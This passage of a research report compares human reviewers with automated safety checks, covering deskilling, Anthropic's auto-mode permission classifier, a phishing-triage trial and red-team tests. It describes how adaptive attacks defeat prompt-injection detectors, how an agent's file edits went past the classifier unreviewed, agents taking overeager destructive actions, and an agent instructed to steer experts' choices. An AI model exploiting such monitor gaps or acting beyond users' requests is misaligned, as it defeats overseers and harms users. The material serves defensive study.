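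In the model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors. If it bore only 30% of the harm, detection at the moment of failure would fall from 50% to 23% with the middle check. An AI developer whose mistakes mostly hurt other people might therefore keep even less skill in reserve.

Over the long run, the strongest check still performs best, with 8.8% of errors missed compared with 15.0% for the weakest. That average already includes the time when the check is out of order, which is about a fifth of the total in the model. For random errors, the average may be the right basis for choosing a check. But an attacker who can choose when to attack would wait for the check to fail, when reviewers miss 78.5% of errors.

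Gan and Gan's result depends on people and the check being substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret, and an organisation with such a tool would have more reason to keep its experts. The model also concerns failures that someone has recognised. In the worked example, auditors needed about a week to be confident that attackers had found a way past the check. Until then, nobody would have begun retraining, and reviewers would have kept trusting the check.

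Retraining that starts after a failure comes too late for the decisions people have to make before it takes effect. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 to meet a detection target without the check. They lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If they start at 1, they meet the target when the check fails, but their skill then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before the training helps. To meet the target throughout, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. If training took eight periods, they would have to start at about 2.09.

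This reserve can be smaller if trainees are close to finishing, or if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice. An organisation that can safely suspend its service until the check works again may need no reserve.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The closest measurement of this kind of loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software was on some days and off on others. They compared examinations done in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

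The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed over those months could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived. They could not adjust for everything, and they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a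 change.

Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skills but put in less effort on days without it. Closer supervision might fix that without retraining. In a letter responding to the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who rely on software to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses for trials to test.

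*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the software was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

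The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had not found more polyps with the software, and they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. For them, the confidence interval excludes a decline in the odds as large as the Polish one but allows a decline of up to about 24%. Unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian one included polyps that were not adenomas and left out small ones.

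Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, called it a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors normally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

A loss of unaided skill would also distort comparisons between people and tools. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI software raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the control groups in such trials may have performed worse than doctors who had never used the software, which would exaggerate its benefit. A developer could likewise overestimate the benefit of its automated check by comparing it with reviewers who already depend on one.

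Bowel growths don't change their appearance to avoid detection, so none of these studies can show how out-of-practice reviewers cope with an adversary who adapts to avoid it. The studies make it plausible that people who use a tool every day get worse at working without it, but they don't establish how much worse or for how long.

### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Some regulators already require recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in that role each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events.

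Some evidence supports such rules. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well pilots flew a precision approach by hand. But this is a correlation, and better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. It can also be hard to know how much practice people get. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually, and three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

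Bainbridge suggested giving plant operators a short period of manual control in every shift. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose scheduled work or simulation for doctors while the AI is off. If the reviewers in the worked example spent 56 hours a quarter on unaided review, matching the shorter of the two reactor requirements, it would take about 11% of full-time work, and the operator would need about 102 reviewers instead of 91.

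Reviewers could spend some of that time reading unflagged items, which would give them practice and also audit the check. With the original check, however, a reviewer would find only about one harmful item in 165 full days of such reading. That is too few to learn from, so practice on real traffic needs added harmful examples. Bainbridge warned that simulators have a similar limit, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses, which seems even more important when an adversary is looking for new attacks.

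### Testing reviewers and limiting their load

Seeded-error tests can provide these examples and also measure skill. Gan and Gan recommend testing people with and without the check, and scoring the check alone on the same cases. If people with the check do worse than they should by combining its evidence with their own, they may be deferring to it, or they and the check may be relying on the same clues. A drop in the check's own score can show that it has stopped working, even if nobody has reported a problem yet. The tests must also include good items, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

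With 100 bad and 100 good cases, such a test can distinguish a team that catches half of errors from one that catches 90%, but it cannot reliably detect the skill lost in a single period of the model. At 3 minutes a case, testing all 91 reviewers once takes 910 hours, so quarterly tests would occupy two or three full-time reviewers. Specialists would also have to prepare new cases and confirm the answers.

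These tests measure only the kinds of error that someone planted. They may also overstate everyday performance, because a reviewer who sees a bad item every few minutes is likely to stay more alert than one who sees one every few months. Planting more bad items in ordinary work could help reviewers stay alert, but Bainbridge warned that if an organisation makes the automation itself fail more often for this purpose, people will stop trusting it.

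Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load, which addresses fatigue more directly but could also be the most expensive remedy. If reviewers became unreliable after 25 items a day, the operator would need 438 reviewers instead of 91 to keep everyone within that limit. If the limit were 50 items a day, it would need 219. The cost depends almost entirely on the real limit for this work, which nobody knows.

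Gan and Gan also estimate the cost of guaranteeing a minimum level of unaided detection. In their illustration, organisations with the two weaker checks already keep enough skill to catch at least half of errors when the check fails, so guaranteeing that level costs them nothing extra. With the strongest check, the guarantee adds about 15% to total costs, which are still about a third lower than with the middle check. This suggests that an organisation can afford both a good check and a reserve of skill, at least for a modest target. Stopping attackers who can try repeatedly requires a much higher target. To catch 99% of errors without the check, the organisation with the middle check would need more than six times the skill it chooses to keep.

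Accepting more false alarms while the check is down could meet part of that requirement. In the illustration, once the strongest check fails, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% would increase detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. The reviewers would also hold up four times as many harmless items.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Gan and Gan summarise it, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes making overseers aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias. Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

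Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if an automated component were unavailable. The American reactor rules cover both points with required shifts and annual tests. Without similar rules, an organisation could appoint a well-trained overseer and still rely on that training years later, even if the person had not since judged a single case without the check.

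## Experiments that compare human, automated and assisted reviewers

A direct way to test whether an automated check can do a reviewer's job is to give both the same items. Anthropic did this in 2026 with the permission prompts of Claude Code, its coding agent. The two-stage classifier described earlier can now answer these prompts in the user's place.

### How a classifier approves an agent's actions

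Anthropic introduced this arrangement, which it calls auto mode, as an option in March 2026. According to its current documentation, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without asking, because reading changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control, which records each change. Shell commands, web requests and connections to outside services go to the classifier.

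For each of these, the classifier receives the user's messages and a list of the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming to own the files it wants to delete. It withholds the tool results so that instructions planted in them can't mislead the classifier, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about anything that looks like a planted instruction.

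The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's explanations and results, it did worse at detecting agents that had overstepped, possibly because a longer record gave the agent more opportunity to frame its actions. When given only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Later versions add a few facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

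When an action is blocked, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue without involving a person, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Claude Code hands decisions back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and it ends the run if no user is present. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured, reaching twenty blocks through false alarms alone would take about 5,000 harmless actions. The number of flagged items that people read, as used in the workload formula, is therefore close to zero. Users can still write rules that force a prompt for commands they want to see.

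### One dangerous command per session

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

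| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, if either could block a command on its own. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have raised the share stopped by little more than half a percentage point.

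The table also shows that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its misses instead of 6. A second reviewer is most useful when it misses different items from the first, so this overlap made the testers less useful as a check on the classifier.

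Suppose again that one action in 10,000 is harmful. Reviewers with the testers' success rate would have to read about 1.75 million prompts to stop one harmful command that the classifier had missed, which would take over 2,400 hours at five seconds a prompt. A far better reviewer, who caught half of the classifier's misses, would still have to read about 180,000 prompts to stop one, which would take roughly 250 hours. That much review could be worth paying for on a system where one bad command destroys a company's data, but on few other systems.

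The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of this decline. But testers who clicked through prompts quickly would also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, and Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Turan's simulated reviewer was perfect when fresh, whereas these testers let through about five in six dangerous commands before they had much time to tire, so shorter shifts would not improve their review much.

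Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Many of the rejected plans were presumably unwelcome rather than dangerous, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand and have an opinion about than with line after line of shell code.

### What the testers could not bring to the task

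The sample was large enough that chance explains almost none of the difference between 13.6% and 89%. It is less clear how well the experiment represents real work, because the testers were not working in their own code. They therefore lacked the main thing a person can add to a classifier, which is a developer's private knowledge of details such as which database is live and what she meant by her request.

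The commands were also plainly dangerous, which should have made the task easy for both the classifier and the testers. Their ranking might change on commands that are harmless in one project and ruinous in another. The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands either, so it is unclear whether the few who blocked the dangerous one recognised it or were more inclined to refuse commands in general.

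Nobody in the study was trying to get past the classifier, and the 89% is for a fixed set of commands. An attacker would look for commands among the remaining 11% to send. The 13.6% for the testers would probably change less, since the testers were hardly reading. Anthropic commissioned separate attacks on auto mode, but no human reviewers faced the same attacks.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. Willison accepted the study's main conclusion, that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He was less convinced by the company's claims about prompt injection and wanted more independent confirmation. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would make the approval prompts and the classifier matter less.

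### Sessions from ordinary use

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7 out of 10 for severity. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

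This comparison is more realistic than the experiment because the users were working on their own projects. But Anthropic did not assign the modes at random. At the time, users had to turn on auto mode themselves, and the company advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the sessions most able to damage a live system stayed under manual approval.

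The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If each mode produced ten serious cases in the same number of sessions, but the pipeline flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though neither mode was safer. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the rate at which the pipeline flagged them, so readers can't rule this out. The result fits the experiment but would not be convincing alone.

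### Why other tests found more misses

In March 2026, before either comparison, Anthropic tested the classifier on the 52 real actions described earlier, and it missed 17%. The 11% miss rate in the August study is within that figure's margin of error, so the two results don't conflict, especially since Anthropic had worked on the classifier in between.

It matters more that Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and the classifier might do better or worse on those. The collection also can't show how well people perform, because a person's refusal was one of the grounds for including an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. A user who writes "clean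 up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to have shared history overwritten. The classifier missed only 5.7% of a separate set of 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out of a project, where permission was rarely in doubt.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, found a much worse miss rate than the company did. It tested auto mode on 128 ambiguous requests for four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket when other people had jobs with similar names on the same system. An action counted as unsafe if it touched anything outside the exact terms of the request. The agent attempted 253 actions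 that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

Part of the gap comes from edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. In the test environment, the records of jobs and stored files were themselves project files, and the agent edited them directly when it couldn't find the usual command. It wasn't trying to evade anything. All 51 unsafe edits went through, accounting for nearly half of the misses. This share would probably be much smaller in a project that contains only source code, where editing a file rarely has an immediate effect on anything outside it.

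Excluding edits, the classifier still allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%). It blocked harmless and unsafe actions at about the same rate, so its verdicts carried almost no information about safety on this material, although repeated attempts at the same blocked command inflate the count of harmless blocks. Changing the threshold would not fix that. To tell a user's own job from a colleague's, the classifier would need the lists that the agent had looked up. Anthropic withholds these as a defence against prompt injection, which here makes honest ambiguity harder to judge.

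Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. One of the four jobs, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, and the miss rate on the other three together was 64%. They ran each request once, in April 2026, with one model as the agent. A Claude model labeled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

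| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Stopped by auto mode | Stopped by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 89% | 13.6% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 83% | not measured |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 94% | not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 30% | not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 19% | not measured |

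The empty cells in the last column are the main gap in this evidence. A person should have the greatest advantage over the classifier on ambiguous requests, since the user who typed "my stale job" knows which job it was. Yet Anthropic measured people only on obvious dangers, and Ji and colleagues didn't measure them at all. A user who approves prompts without reading them would lose this advantage, but users might properly read a prompt that appeared only for ambiguous deletions and listed what would be deleted. Until someone tests that, the study of 1,053 testers supports replacing routine approvals but provides little evidence about approvals of ambiguous requests.

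Better information could also help the classifier without involving a person. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, Singapore Management University, 2026) compared six existing approval systems on tasks where an innocent-looking command started a harmful tool. One of the six was auto mode, with another company's model as its classifier. Depending on the system, between 35% and 94% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers then tested their own approver, which first runs each command in an isolated copy and judges its effects. With it, 8% of the tasks ended in harm, and it blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks. They designed both the approver and the tasks, which favours their result. But the approach addresses the right problem, because a reviewer who saw only the command would lack the same information the classifiers did.

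### Combining a person with a check

Many organisations show a human reviewer the automated check's verdict and let the reviewer decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in tasks that involved deciding between options, as reviewing does. Combinations did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Most of the experiments predate current language models, but the pattern has an obvious explanation that doesn't depend on the model. To benefit from a more accurate AI, people have to know when to defer to it, and they often overrule it when it is right.

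Evidence from code review at about the same time was more encouraging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but they helped by throwing out some of its false alarms. OpenAI funded this work and used the critiques to improve its training data.

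### Security analysts who see an AI's verdict

In 2025, Microsoft ran a randomised trial with professional reviewers to test a product it sells for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). Most such reports are harmless. In a random sample from Microsoft's own staff, only about 12% of the emails were malicious.

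Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 emails to judge. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and reasoning for every email, with the suspected ones first. A third received the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them. The agent had judged all the sample emails correctly, so Bono added two errors to each queue by hand, changing the verdict on one malicious email to "not malicious" and on one harmless email to "malicious". With these errors the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, and 80% of its flags were correct, which Bono says is close to its performance on large samples.

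In normal use, the product closes every email that it classifies as harmless, and analysts read only the rest. During the trial they read everything, and Bono later calculated what would have happened if they had skipped the emails that the agent had cleared. Analysts with an error-free agent would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without one. With the flawed agent and a queue in which 20% of emails were malicious, they would have found 3.1 times as many. About four fifths of the gain came from the emails that nobody had to open. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts took about 51 seconds per email and unaided analysts about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

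Unaided analysts caught 79% of malicious emails, but only 42% of their flags were correct. Analysts who read only what the flawed agent had flagged caught 70%, and 88% of their flags were correct. Bono's conclusion that the tool doesn't reduce protection is too strong. He found no statistically significant loss in the share caught, but he had set out to see whether that share would stay within a narrow band of manual work, for instance 3 percentage points. His adjusted estimate is a drop of 4 points, and a trial of this size can't show that the true drop is smaller.

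His main comparison is between assisted and unaided analysts, but the assisted analysts can also be compared with the agent alone. The flawed agent alone would have caught 80% of the malicious emails, ten points more than with analysts confirming its flags, because the analysts dismissed 12% of the malicious emails it had correctly flagged. They also removed nearly half of its false alarms. This is roughly what the pooled experiments and the code critics suggest would happen. A person who reviews only what an automated check has flagged improves the accuracy of the flags but can only lower the share of harm caught.

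### When the agent clears a malicious email

Unaided analysts missed 17% of the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while analysts who could see the agent's verdict missed 46%. This is the result most directly relevant to adaptive adversaries. The assisted analysts accepted the agent's false alarms only slightly more often than unaided analysts raised the same alarms themselves, so automation bias here took the form of relaxing when the agent reported nothing wrong.

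Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared is of little use, because they will mostly agree with it. His figures also support hiding the agent's verdict from any analysts who check cleared emails. The table applies his published rates to a flawed agent and to one whose attackers have learned to get more emails past it. It assumes that analysts would behave as they did in the trial, and that those who can't see the verdict would do as well on cleared emails as unaided analysts did.

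| Who reads what | Malicious emails caught if the agent catches 80% | If attackers reduce this to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts read only flagged emails | 70% | 53% |
| Analysts also read cleared emails and see the verdict | 81% | 74% |
| Analysts also read cleared emails without the verdict | 87% | 86% |
| Analysts read everything without AI | 79% | 79% |

When analysts read the cleared emails blind, the agent's decline hardly matters, because they catch most of what it starts to miss. When they read only the flagged emails, the ones it starts to miss get through, and nothing in the analysts' queue reveals this. However, most emails are cleared, so reading them all gives up most of the time saved. An operator would have time to read a sample, which would reveal the attack but not stop much of it.

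These numbers come from one sitting with 25 emails and a tool the analysts had never used. Analysts might trust the agent more after months of correct verdicts, or less after a bad miss. The malicious emails came from ordinary attackers who had not designed them to get past this agent. Bono created the agent's errors by attaching a plausible false explanation to emails it had judged correctly. An attacker who can fool the agent may produce emails that also fool people, as the shared misses in Anthropic's study suggest. If so, even the blind readers would do worse than 83% on those emails.

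Other tools in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, leave every decision with the analyst. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that researchers built after working in such a centre. They saw analysts collect the same kinds of evidence from several systems for every alert, then make a decision that depended on local knowledge. The companion therefore gathers the evidence and drafts the report. The researchers used it on their own alerts first, then offered it for four months to analysts whom managers considered experienced. A tool like this can shorten each review but can't reduce the number of reviews, so it saves at most the time analysts spent gathering evidence and writing reports. It also depends on a supply of experienced analysts, who presumably learned the work by gathering evidence themselves.

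The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is critical. It leaves people to recognise threats unlike those the AI was trained on. This division of labour is reasonable in principle, but the AI is likely to give a reassuring verdict on a new kind of threat, and Bono found that reassuring verdicts made analysts less careful.

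### How far experts follow an agent

In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether experts show more independence on a long analysis than the analysts in Microsoft's trial, who judged emails one after another. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts experienced in working out causes from data used Claude Code to evaluate an invented advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The analysts didn't know that the researchers had instructed each agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

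Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time; 50% would have meant no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their choices, and only 15% acknowledged where it came from. About half thought their final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

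Since both options were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that experts would accept a bad argument as readily. The effect on the final recommendation was also smaller. When the agent's choice favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, against 36% otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that when the researchers also counted the option of prolonging the programme, the effect on the overall recommendation was statistically significant in an unadjusted analysis but not in their main model, even though both tests were one-sided. The analysts' poor self-knowledge does carry over to safety review, because it means an organisation can't rely on its reviewers to know whether they are still judging for themselves.

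Other research did use wrong advice. TecnoAndroid reports that Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions with deliberately false AI suggestions, in five experiments published in July 2026. Participants could always answer that they didn't know, but they chose that answer much less often when they had the suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants could not easily check the answers. A reviewer in that position has very little verification capacity, and an attacker who controls the AI's advice also controls most of the reviewer's decisions.

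### Fewer people or more items

Each of these experiments fixed the number of items or the task and recorded speed or accuracy. None measured staffing, so they don't show what an employer would do with the time saved.

Microsoft's trial points towards organisations reviewing more reports rather than employing fewer reviewers. Bono suggests that some organisations used to find too few malicious emails per hour to justify assigning analysts to these reports, and that the agent makes this work worthwhile. Such an organisation was reading only a small share of its reports, so the agent would add to its human work. An organisation that already read every report could cut analyst time by most of what Bono calculated, as long as it accepted that nobody would see the emails the agent cleared.

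In the analysis of the farm programme, people with the agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the 11 analysts who had chosen to work without AI. Three of the 50 people with the agent made serious methodological errors, as did six of the 11 without it. According to Mediafax, the researchers warned that those without AI were less experienced on average, so the agent may account for little of either difference.

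Anthropic reports that, among business customers of Claude Code, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Developers who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive. But if auto mode caused even part of this increase, time once spent on approvals went into producing more code, which somebody has to review before it goes into use. Two of the customers Anthropic describes use auto mode this way. Engineers at Adobe receive finished pull requests to review, and research agents at Nuro work overnight and have pull requests ready for review by morning.

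Anthropic's workforce is an example of how this can develop, although the evidence is the company's own account and has no comparison group. According to a company report summarised by Inc. Russia, Anthropic's agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. By August 2026, the agents were working six hours for every hour staff worked, and engineers were submitting five times as many code changes as six months earlier. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Even a nontechnical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees by then and was still growing, while the share of junior staff in its technical teams had fallen from 21% at the start of 2025 to 14%.

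## Tests of automated checks against attackers who adapt

Neither Anthropic's tester study nor Microsoft's email trial included attackers who adapted to the automated check. Real attackers can look at what failed and try something else. Only some tests of automated checks allow for this, and the checks usually perform much worse in those tests.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set is a list of attacks written before testing starts. The tester runs each one against the check and counts how many succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines an adaptive attack as one in which the attacker observes the result of each attempt against the defence in use and revises the next one. Stricter tests also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

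A good score on a fixed set of attacks may mean only that the check recognises those attacks, because developers often train their checks on similar published examples. The score is also an average, which matters little to an attacker. If one attack in a hundred works, whoever finds it can keep using it until someone fixes the check.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, a model trained to resist injected instructions, let 2% of attacks succeed on a standard fixed test and 96% when the attacker adapted.

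Four of the 12 defenses were separate detectors that block whatever looks unsafe, much like the automated checks that platforms use. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem, and detectors strict enough to catch these attacks would have blocked much more harmless material. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

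If every attacker in the worked example were this successful, the check would catch 100 of the 1,000 harmful items a day instead of 950, and its queue would need 84 reviewers instead of 91.

Nasr and colleagues tested a worst case, giving their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could fail and did not study how much effort that took. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* used attackers who saw only the outcomes of their attempts. These attackers had a success rate of at most 50% against a group of defences, three of which Nasr and colleagues had also tested. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on how hard the attacker tried, and a more determined attacker may do better.

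### One round of attack and repair

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the company's two-week engagement with Anthropic to test Anthropic's automated check. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, and also ran existing benchmarks and dynamic attacks. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations for strengthening the check. The retest after the repair included a set of attacks withheld from Anthropic's engineers.

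Anthropic reports that on the held-out set, the repaired check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had first missed 12 of 100 attacks, the repair would catch six of those but miss about two of the other 88, leaving about eight misses. This is close to the published result for the shared and held-out attacks together, where the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In the example, new misses would cancel nearly a third of the gain, so a retest has to include attacks that the check already stopped.

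The held-out set makes the result more convincing because the engineers could not have tuned the check to those attacks. But Anthropic compares both versions of the check on the same attacks, so the retest doesn't measure what an attacker could do after studying the repaired version. Measuring that would take another round of attacks. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the repaired check blocked harmless actions, and a check can catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall.

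Apollo's work also left Anthropic with questions that more testing can't answer. Someone has to decide whether the check should step in when an agent makes a risky change or only when it publishes the change, and what counts as a user's permission during a task that lasts days. They also have to decide which data can safely go to which destinations, and how much information the check should receive.

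### Attacks designed for another model

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company prepared 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

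This is weak evidence of how well the automated check works, because nearly all attacks failed even without it. With the permission checks switched off, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a check can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated approval, a reduction of about 70%.

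Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it tested. The attacks were therefore unfamiliar to every tested model, but nobody had adapted them to those models or their checks. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence of a low success rate than it appears. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent cases, and the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

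Anthropic published the evaluation on 7 August 2026. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. One succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another succeeded in three and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate, but they are enough to show that the earlier result of zero didn't hold against an attacker targeting this product.

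### How long experts need to break safeguards

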